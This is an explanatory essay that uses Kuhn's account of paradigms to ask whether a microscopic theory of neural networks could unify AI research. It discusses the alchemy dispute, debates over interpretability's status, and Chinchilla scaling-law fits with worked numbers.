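# Whether a microscopic theory of neural networks can give AI research a paradigm

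## Paradigms, and what counts as a microscopic theory

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind most current AI, including the chatbots that write text and computer code. Engineers set up a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes the numbers until the outputs are good, so no one writes down the rules the program follows. This works very well, but there is still no generally accepted theory of why it works or of what a finished network is doing inside.

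Some researchers expect a theory of neural networks to come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computation each small piece of a trained network performs. They hope that an account of the pieces would do for AI research what a *paradigm* does for a mature science. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, gave the word this sense, but people use it loosely enough that it needs some care.

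### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

A paradigm is, broadly, the set of concepts, methods, model solutions and standards of evidence that a research community shares. Kuhn used the term loosely in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. In a 1969 postscript, he reduced them to two. The first is the whole set of shared commitments. The second is one element of that set, the concrete solved problem that other researchers copy, which he renamed the "exemplar". Kuhn considered the exemplar the deeper idea. It is also easier to miss, because people who want a paradigm for their field tend to picture a grand theory.

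Electricity is Kuhn's best-known case. According to his chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views about the nature of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as the basic phenomena, treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, but had as much trouble with conduction. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which fit conduction but left many cases of attraction and repulsion unexplained. The people in all these groups did real experiments, and most of them read each other's work.

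Kuhn calls such a field "pre-paradigm" (now usually "pre-paradigmatic"). Without a shared framework, all facts seem about equally relevant, so people collect the ones that are easiest to find, many of them from crafts and technology. Even a large collection can omit important facts. For example, almost none of the early compilations on electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect seemed mechanical.

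The fluid school got out of this with the Leyden jar, which came out of several people's attempts in the 1740s to bottle electricity as if it were a fluid. The jar is a glass bottle with one conductor on the inside and another on the outside, and it stores charge and can deliver a nasty shock. Franklin's explanation, in a 1747 letter to Peter Collinson, was that whatever quantity of "electrical fire" goes in at the top, an equal quantity leaves at the bottom, so one side's surplus equals the other side's deficit. Whewell (1858), in *Laws of Electric Phenomena*, later described the shock as the equilibrium being restored when the inside and outside are connected.

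Franklin's theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, and it didn't settle what electricity is. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two fluids in place of one. Electricians soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps kept working productively. But the theory gave everybody a sense of which experiments were worth doing. Kuhn points out that few new kinds of electrical phenomena were discovered in the half-century after 1740, yet the writings of Coulomb and Volta near the end of that period seem further from Franklin's than Franklin's do from those of the sixteenth century. This change did not come from having more data. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb, guided by the theory, built special apparatus to measure the force between point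 charges and found an inverse-square law.

Kuhn calls work of this kind normal science. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* compares it to a jigsaw, because the solver can assume that a solution exists and rules limit what counts as one. Scientists do most of this work by modelling new solutions on earlier ones. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to reach the same height on another, and he learned to see this as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a bundle of Galileo's idealised pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water spurting from a tank by treating the flow like Huygens's pendulum. A single law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", covers all of these problems, but Kuhn thinks the statement is nearly useless to anyone who has not worked through the examples.

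An anomaly is a result that the accepted framework should explain but does not. It can be hard to notice, because standard instruments also embody expectations. Kuhn's *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* recounts how Priestley and Lavoisier both tested their samples of oxygen by mixing two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide over water and measuring what remained. Common air left about one volume. Oxygen did too, so both men took it for a form of air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left over.

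A paradigm can survive a known anomaly. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn describes how physicists lived with this discrepancy until 1750, when Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the theory was wrong. Mercury's motion also disagreed with Newton's theory, and only general relativity, which came out of a different crisis, resolved that discrepancy. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the two anomalies would prove serious.

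A crisis begins when an anomaly goes unsolved for so long, or blocks something so important, that leading people in the field make it their main problem. They try increasingly different patches, and the rules the field had agreed on become less clear. Then either the old methods solve the problem after all, the field leaves it for a later generation, or a rival framework appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it. Kuhn insists that contrary evidence alone never makes scientists give up a paradigm; they do so only by adopting another. A field with no shared framework can have many surprises but no anomalies in this sense, because its members never agreed on what to expect.

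### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each label, such as "dog". For a language model the input encodes a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. In between lie layers of simple units, by loose analogy called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum, for instance one that replaces negative values by zero:

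a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's *activation*, which feeds into the next layer. Language models also contain other kinds of layer, notably attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. In every kind of layer, the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this number is the *loss*. For a language model it is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. *Gradient descent* then reduces it in small steps: work out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

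θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

A toy network with one weight w predicts wx for an input x. It has one training example, where x is 2 and the correct answer y is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the weight increases by 1.6, to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. Training a large model means repeating this for billions of weights at once, on small batches drawn from a very large collection of text.

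Anyone with a copy of a network can read off every weight and activation, and the operations are mostly multiplication and addition. In that narrow sense, a complete microscopic description of every network already exists, but it explains very little, just as a list of the position of every molecule in the air would explain very little about the weather.

### The gas example

The labels "microscopic" and "macroscopic" are an analogy to sciences that study one thing at two scales. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay by one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, uses the example of a gas. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is macroscopic because it relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature without reference to individual molecules. It works very well until the gas condenses.

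How badly it then fails is easy to check with steam. Cool some steam at ordinary atmospheric pressure from 101 to 99 degrees Celsius, and by the law its volume should fall by about half a percent. In fact it turns to water and shrinks by a factor of roughly 1,600. Nothing in PV = nRT gives any warning of this. The warning comes from the molecules, which take up room and attract one another, two facts that the ideal law ignores. Van der Waals put both into the equation in 1873:

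(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* measures the attraction between the molecules and *b* the space they occupy. At high temperature and low density the corrections hardly matter, so the finer theory also shows where the old law is still reliable. At low enough temperatures, the curve of pressure against volume includes a stretch that no stable gas could follow, which indicates condensation. Olah suggests that predicting exceptions like this one might be among the best signs of success for a microscopic field.

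The macroscopic quantities of a neural network include its loss. The best-known macroscopic regularities are *scaling laws*, empirical formulas that describe how the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the data or the computing power. A microscopic theory would explain a trained network through its small parts and their interactions. The parts usually proposed are *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and *circuits*, which are sets of features and the weights through which they jointly carry out a computation. Olah asks whether such a theory could explain exceptions to the scaling laws.

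The analogy makes the programme look more promising than it should in one respect. Molecules of steam are all alike, so two constants can describe an enormous number of them. Nobody expects the parts of a language model to be alike in that way, and Olah draws at least as often on anatomy and cell biology, where there are many different kinds of parts to catalogue.

### Three claims that people run together

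The case for a microscopic paradigm contains three separate claims:

1. AI research lacks a paradigm.
2. A microscopic theory of neural networks could serve as one.
3. Starting from the small parts is the best way to get one.

Someone could accept that AI has no paradigm and still doubt that features and circuits will ever supply one. It is also possible to believe that a microscopic theory can exist but that the direct route to it is hopeless. A well reverse-engineered circuit is some evidence that such a theory is possible, but almost none that the direct route is better than the alternatives.

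Whether AI research lacks a paradigm depends on which group of researchers is meant. Kuhn came to hold that a paradigm primarily governs a group of practitioners rather than a subject. He also came to think that the competing schools of an immature science have paradigms of a sort, but not the sort that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to solving them and reliably rewards skill. Even for a single subfield, the answer can depend on how its researchers are grouped. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a blog post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, but grants that the field could well be pre-paradigmatic when viewed as part of machine learning.

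History gives some support to the idea that a theory of small parts can provide a paradigm. After about 1630, most physical scientists assumed that nature consists of tiny corpuscles and that their shape, size, motion and interaction explain every phenomenon. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn describes how this commitment determined what they thought existed, what form they expected laws to take and which problems they worked on. Robert Boyle, for example, paid special attention to chemical reactions that looked like corpuscles rearranging themselves. But the electricians before Franklin also drew on some version of this philosophy in all their theories, and they had nearly as many theories as experimenters. Agreeing that the answer lies in the small parts evidently unites a field much less than agreeing on a solved problem.

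The claim about the best route is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing routes. Olah prefers to start small because it is easy to find illusory support for a mistaken high-level guess about a network, but he concedes that macroscopic theories can be developed before microscopic ones, just as biologists studied hereditary traits before anyone knew about DNA. Chemistry is a stronger example. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared the tools that came out of Dalton's atomic theory, such as combining weights, while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. The rival routes in AI include plain trial and measurement, and "learning mechanics", a proposed mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities from first principles.

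### Four tests

Kuhn's account suggests four things to look for when deciding whether a research programme has produced a paradigm, though he left no checklist himself. The four are a working interpretation of Kuhn, and a programme can do well on some while failing others. They should not require completeness, because Kuhn says a new paradigm is at first largely "a promise of success discoverable in selected and still incomplete examples".

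1. Agreed basic objects. Researchers should be able to say what the parts are and to identify the same ones when they look at the same network. They need not agree on the ultimate nature of the parts. Symmer's two fluids did no harm to electrical research, and doubts about atoms did not stop chemists from using combining weights.

2. Model solutions that others can extend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three jobs for an exemplar: it suggests new puzzles, it suggests how to approach them, and it sets the standard for judging the answers. Admiration is not enough here. Other people have to be able to take the solution and do the next problem with it, as Huygens did with Galileo's pendulum.

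3. Agreed standards for accepting an explanation. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths must show, from optical theory, that its readings are the quantity that the theory calls wavelength. If he cannot, Kuhn remarks, his colleagues may decide that he has measured nothing at all. A claim that some part of a network detects dogs, say, needs a comparable demonstration, and researchers need to agree on what would count as one.

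4. Predictions about whole networks that researchers need. Among the values that scientists share, Kuhn puts accurate prediction near the top, and quantitative prediction above qualitative. The word "need" goes somewhat beyond him. He thought a good puzzle could be quite unimportant in itself, and that a paradigm can even cut a community off from socially important problems. But he also held that paradigms win their place by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute, and for AI many of those concern what an entire system will do: how well it will perform after more training, when it will fail, whether it will behave in new circumstances as it did in tests. A theory confined to small circuits would not meet this test, however exact it was about them.

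## Whether AI research lacks a paradigm

The question is best answered separately for three groups: all AI researchers, those who do deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and those who do mechanistic interpretability. Evidence about one group is often nearly useless for judging another.

### AI as a whole

The broadest version of the claim dates from shortly before deep learning became dominant. Burfoot (2011) wrote in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, a draft book about scientific method, that AI is "quite simply, a field without a paradigm". Many people had proposed definitions of intelligence, but none had caught on, so researchers didn't agree on which questions were important. Burfoot thought they instead chose questions that their favourite methods could attack.

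Burfoot's main evidence was the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a mature field, the early chapters of a textbook cover basic theory and the later ones apply it. Russell and Norvig's early chapters cover topics such as searching through the possible moves in a game, and their later ones cover language, perception and robots. A roboticist could do fine without knowing any of the early material. Burfoot did not blame Russell and Norvig, who had described the field as it was.

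AI researchers proposed paradigms, but Burfoot thought they worked badly. Planning researchers, for example, spent decades on STRIPS, a notation in which the state of the world is a list of propositions ("truck A is in Miami") and an action deletes some of them and adds others. They also shared benchmark problems, such as delivering packages with as little time and fuel as possible. But theorists proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is very probably no fast method that solves every case. Burfoot suspected that planning programs with better scores were mostly exploiting peculiarities of the benchmarks.

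He judged computer chess much more favourably. An idea counted as a contribution if it made a program play better, which researchers could test easily and objectively by playing some games. The goal also produced a supply of solvable puzzles, such as how to skip branches of the game tree that cannot affect the best move. Progress was gradual but steady from the first limited program in 1951 to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programmers had no theory of intelligence, so by Burfoot's criteria a shared goal and a reliable way to measure progress towards it can be enough for a paradigm. The planning researchers also had a shared measure, but they used scores at delivering packages as a stand-in for their real goal of a general planner, whereas chess programmers measured the winning they were aiming for.

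Burfoot proposed data compression as a paradigm. If a program gives probability *p* to the word that comes next in a text, it can store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so better predictions produce a smaller file. He predicted that a small community devoted to compressing English would eventually reuse its best theory for translation, parsing and other standard language tasks, and do dramatically better than the specialists.

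This looks rather good in hindsight. Apart from the size of the model, which Burfoot also wanted to count, the quantity he proposed to minimise is the loss that developers use to train language models, and one such model can now do all of those tasks. But he was wrong about what the successful compressor would look like. He expected a growing theory of text that included rules of grammar, and he expected compression to favour models with relatively few parameters. Instead, the successful models are networks with billions of weights that nobody knows how to read as a theory. Language researchers now have the kind of shared objective that Burfoot said was missing, but not the understanding he expected to come with it.

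Researchers still do not agree on what intelligence is. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name did not define it, and early researchers each worked on particular abilities and judged progress by the standards of their own programme. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical analysis, Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind cites a collection of some seventy definitions and thinks it unrealistic to expect a universal one. The lack of an agreed definition affects how experts judge the same systems. One group concluded that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could reasonably count as an early form of artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that current systems were not as smart as a household cat. According to Nguyen, the two sides used the same word for different things, the first for the range of things the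 model could do and the second for planning and reasoning.

Nguyen uses the word "paradigm" for several frameworks within AI, including symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules; classical statistical learning, which relies on models simple enough to analyse mathematically; and deep learning. Kuhn would have used the word more strictly. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), a critique of an earlier borrowing of his term by computer scientists, stresses that normal science in his sense begins only when a single paradigm wins wide acceptance. AI's frameworks overlapped for decades, and their supporters disagreed about what counted as a good result, which seems more like the competing schools of electrical research before Franklin.

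So AI as a whole lacks a paradigm, even now that most of the field does deep learning. This isn't very damaging, because "AI" names an ambition, and the people who share it don't all work on the same problems. Engineering as a whole has no single paradigm either, but engineers can still build reliable bridges.

### The alchemy dispute

Deep learning is a more interesting case because its practitioners do form something like one community. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a "test of time" award at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

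Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes AI research as accumulating tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly. It compares this to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, then at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. In his view, theorists like simple phenomena and won't take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. Machine-learning researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with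 proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked, because they had no guarantee of converging on a good solution. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

LeCun's history is a good defence of working without a theory, but with it he also concedes that the theory is missing. It also doesn't show how long the theory might take to arrive. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column sympathetic to LeCun, adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for millennia before the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion appeared in the nineteenth century. The steam engine is also an awkward precedent for a microscopic paradigm, because Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824 without any account of molecules.

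Rahimi wasn't asking for much theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said that the problem was one of teaching. Newcomers find deep learning mystifying because experts talk about entire models and not about "small building blocks", and he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people pass on what they had learned. By building blocks he meant pieces of shared know-how at any scale, so this was not a call for a microscopic theory. Rahimi and Recht's follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), says that the most important part of rigour is better experiments. They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, and complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work.

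One of their examples concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Practitioners change a network's design until gradient descent, or a variant, can train it. An optimiser that reduces the error on the training examples faster can then give worse results on new examples, because people selected the design to suit the old optimiser. Explaining why the network works therefore requires studying the optimiser and the design together.

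Another of the talk's examples turned out to be an ordinary software bug. The talk had presented trouble after a change in numerical rounding as a sign that gradient descent is unstable. A colleague then discovered that the change had rounded 0.999, a setting of the Adam optimiser, to exactly 1, which makes the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted this explanation but stood by two other cases, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different solution. A good theory of training would probably have made the two experts suspicious of the rounding example earlier.

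According to the news report *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed concrete habits at a later conference, such as deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works and running basic sanity tests on the results.

*Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* quotes Kuhn's view that "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution" are typical of the pre-paradigm period. The alchemy dispute only partly fits that description. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how much effort to put into explanation and what a decent explanation would be, but neither disputed how to tell that a method works or doubted that deep learning worked very well.

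### Shared benchmarks, code and data

That agreement about what works is the basis for saying deep learning already has a paradigm. The statistician David Donoho gave probably the best account of it in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes the speed of recent progress to "frictionless reproducibility", a combination of shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and open challenges in which everyone tries to improve the same score. With all three, a student can download the best existing result, change one thing, and find out the same day whether it helped.

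Deep learning does well on some of Kuhn's tests for a paradigm. Researchers can extend an exemplary solution by editing it, they agree on how to score a result, and skill is usually rewarded. By the criteria Burfoot uses to count chess as a paradigm, deep learning has one too.

Nguyen's paper divides rigour in AI into three kinds. *Conceptual rigour* is clarity about terms and basic assumptions. *Epistemic rigour* makes findings into scientific knowledge, and requires reproducible results, predictions and explanations. *Operational rigour* aims to make systems perform reliably in use, through benchmarks, testing, monitoring and safety procedures. Nguyen argues that operational rigour dominates modern deep learning and "substitutes for" prior understanding. Aeronautical engineers also test heavily, but theory already constrains how their designs can behave.

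Even reproducibility, where deep learning looks strongest, is weaker than Donoho's account implies. Nguyen borrows a distinction between reproducing a result, where a fresh implementation gives statistically similar numbers, and reproducing an inference, where the wider conclusion holds when the experimental setup changes. Different implementations of the same algorithm can perform quite differently, and conclusions about which algorithm is best often change when researchers try more settings. Sharing code makes it easy to get the same number again but does little to show that the conclusion was right.

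Most successful results in AI research come from exploration. Researchers start from a baseline that works and see what improves it, and they rarely set out to confirm a theory's predictions. Nguyen names two far-reaching exceptions, scaling laws and a family of theories about networks with infinitely wide layers. The infinite-width theories have let engineers work out how settings such as the learning rate should change as a model grows. But researchers often cannot use existing theory to specify in advance when a network will stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

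Explanation is the weakest of the three. Nguyen points out that medicine and neuroscience also have incomplete theories, and nobody calls them alchemy. Deep learning differs partly because networks learn features with no readable properties, whereas an electron has a mass and a spin. It also lacks distinct levels of explanation. A biologist can often tell whether a question is about cells or molecules, but a network's odd behaviour could come from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure, the data or some mixture. Interpretability researchers hope to make the features readable, but that may not help much with behaviour that is best explained by the data.

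Nguyen argues that AI can advance quickly without explanation keeping up because researchers can optimise a system directly for the number they use to judge it, which doctors and physicists can't do. Explanation also stays behind because every generation of models has new abilities and new ways to fail. Not all AI has developed this way. People could trace exactly what a symbolic program did, although it broke down outside narrow settings, and classical statistical learning advanced together with its mathematics. Nguyen therefore considers the present imbalance a historical accident that later approaches might correct. He supports his account with history and examples and does not measure how researchers divide their effort, but the account fits what both sides of the alchemy dispute assumed.

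The field's response to an anomaly also suggests that benchmarks don't fully serve as a paradigm. Classical theory suggested that a model with too many parameters would fit its training examples closely and then do badly on new ones, but larger neural networks tend to do better on new examples. Theorists have worked on this anomaly since. Practitioners could keep making networks larger and checking the scores, because their practice had never depended on the theory. Unlike Franklin's theory, which gave electricians expectations that an experiment could upset, a benchmark mostly ranks the entries.

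The claim that deep learning has no paradigm is therefore too strong. Its practitioners share methods, model solutions and standards for performance, but not an explanation of why the methods work or a standard for judging such an explanation. Whether this matters depends on their goal. Nguyen expects that operational rigour can take research quite far towards more general capabilities. He doubts that it is enough for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, because alignment requires knowing whether a system would keep to those goals in conditions unlike its training.

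### Interpretability

In *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that made "features" and "circuits" the standard vocabulary, Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic. They said a particular difficulty was that the field had no shared way to evaluate work. Researchers with a background in deep learning wanted a numerical metric, while those from human–computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and his colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could refute.

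Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, rejects the label. His post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, from June 2025, argues that the field took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. The list is long:

| What interpretability researchers use | Where Sharkey finds it earlier |
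|---|---|
| The idea that networks represent things | A basic assumption of both older fields |
| Representations spread over many neurons | Both older fields |
| Representations added on top of one another in the same neurons | Connectionism, for example Smolensky (1990) |
| Abstract representations built from simpler ones | Accounts of the visual system |
| Looking for the inputs that activate a neuron most | Hubel and Wiesel's work on single neurons (1959) |
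| Changing or removing a part to see what it does | Burning or cooling brain tissue, or stimulating neurons with light |
| Dimensionality reduction and sparse coding | Data analysis in computational neuroscience |
| Accepting a neuron with an interesting role as a finding, such as a "Donald Trump" neuron (2021) | The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain (2005) |

Sharkey does not think the field was lucky to inherit this paradigm from computational neuroscience, which has made slow progress. He attributes that to how hard brains are to study. But he says a paradigm can exist even if researchers are unhappy with it.

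Within it he sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that trained networks had any intelligible structure, so finding and documenting some was a contribution in itself. This wave ran into difficulty because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers began to study those directions instead of single neurons. They looked for them with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025, as unsolved anomalies accumulated and attempts to use the dictionaries for practical tasks gave mixed results.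 His own group's method, which splits up the weights instead of the activations, might contribute to a third wave, but he says it does not yet amount to one.

The scheme is plausible as history, but the first crisis is a problem for the argument that interpretability inherited neuroscience's paradigm. Neuroscientists had known since perhaps 1998 that a neuron can have several roles, which they call "mixed selectivity". Sharkey calls it a curious deviation that interpretability researchers had not absorbed this. If they had been working inside the neuroscience paradigm, they should have expected such neurons from the start. Kuhn's paradigms pass to newcomers through worked examples, and at least on this point, interpretability researchers had not learned the examples. Some of what looks like inheritance may be a resemblance that is easier to see afterwards.

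Commenters on the post had related doubts. One, with a background in neuroscience, noted that many of the ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much less separate, so it is a stretch to credit them to neuroscience. Removing a part to see what happens is also about the most basic experiment in any science. The same commenter granted that neuroscientists kept thinking about these ideas while computer scientists mostly set them aside. Another asked why Sharkey had left out research on explainable machine learning, which had already discussed many of the same difficulties.

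Sharkey concedes that in machine learning, interpretability has had to fight for recognition and is still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He prefers the neuroscience view because of his route into the field. His concession matters for whether a microscopic theory could give AI research a paradigm, because mostly machine-learning researchers would have to adopt it, and few of them will do so just because neuroscientists find the concepts familiar.

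One commenter objected that if "pre-paradigmatic" is wrong, people need something else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Someone suggested saying that it "lacks good paradigms". The first commenter agreed that this meant the same thing but wanted a single word, because the condition affects how to do research and build up a field. Sharkey told another commenter that he wasn't sure the question made much difference to what anyone should do.

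Sharkey has the stronger argument about the word "paradigm" as Kuhn uses it, since a bad paradigm is still a paradigm. But his list is much stronger on concepts and methods than on standards. The standard he describes is for publication, and it requires showing that a neuron appears to take part in some interesting representation or computation. Researchers can agree that such a finding is worth reporting and still have no agreed way to establish that the interpretation is correct, the difficulty Olah and his colleagues raised in 2020. The fairest criticism of interpretability is that it has a common vocabulary and common tools but no common test for telling a true explanation from an attractive one.

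## What research by trial and measurement achieves and leaves unexplained

Developers of large models need to know which version of a network will perform best, and the reliable way to find out is to train the versions and compare them.

### From small experiments to a large model

The main difficulty is that a developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so it has to do its trial and error on small models and extrapolate. A well-documented example is Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters) that DeepMind trained in 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind developed it.

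Hoffmann and colleagues developed Chinchilla partly by changing one ingredient at a time. DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had used the Adam optimiser. They trained models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters with Adam and then with a variant called AdamW. AdamW gave a lower final loss, so they used it for Chinchilla without needing to know why it was better. But AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training, so a researcher who had stopped the runs halfway to save money would have picked Adam.

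The bigger decision was how to spend the computing budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or word-fragment) of text. Two of these compute the prediction, and about four work out how to change the weights. With N parameters and D tokens, the cost is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

and for a fixed budget a larger model has to read less text.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied this trade-off and concluded that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built larger and larger models and trained many of them on roughly 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on slightly less text.

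Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways:

1. For each budget, they looked up which run had reached the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model. The loss plotted against size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a formula to all the final losses.

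All three methods implied that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann's team also compared their rule directly with Kaplan's at a budget of 10²¹ operations, where Kaplan's rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one performed better.

Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because of the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers normally shrink it on a schedule that ends when training ends. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the steps were still large. This overstated the losses of short runs. Short runs matter most at small budgets, so the rule underestimated the best model size for a small budget and overestimated how fast that size should grow with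 the budget.

For about two years, the field followed a badly extrapolated curve, at great expense, until more training runs exposed the mistake. The method corrected its own error, which counts in its favour, but the episode also shows how much can depend on a detail that nobody thinks is important.

### The scaling law and a worked example

The formula from the third method has become the standard form of a scaling law for language models:

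L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps.

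Researchers find the five constants from a grid of small runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes the usual procedure when the runs also differ in settings such as the learning rate: keep only the run with the lowest loss for each combination of N and D, then fit the curve to those. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the formula gives:

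| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Model term, A/N^0.34 | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| Data term, B/D^0.28 | 0.2511 | 0.1632 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher and Chinchilla cost about the same to train. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but it was trained on nearly five times as much text, which lowers the loss by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 raises the geometric average probability of the correct token only from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Yet Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test that Hoffmann's team tried, and its smaller size also made it much cheaper to run.

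The formula also shows how to divide a budget. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less text, which leaves the cost unchanged. The model term falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about β per cent of its value. The division is optimal when these changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the compute budget. When α and β are equal, the power is zero, so the same ratio is best at every budget.

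With the published constants, Chinchilla does not satisfy the condition. The left side is 0.34 × 0.0835, or 0.028, and the right side is 0.28 × 0.1632, or 0.046, so an even smaller model trained on more text should have done better. These constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter, which is close to what the other two methods recommended.

### Errors and limits in the fit

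Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason for the discrepancy. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's size and budget from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these runs poorly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. They had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second mistake.

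The corrected law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

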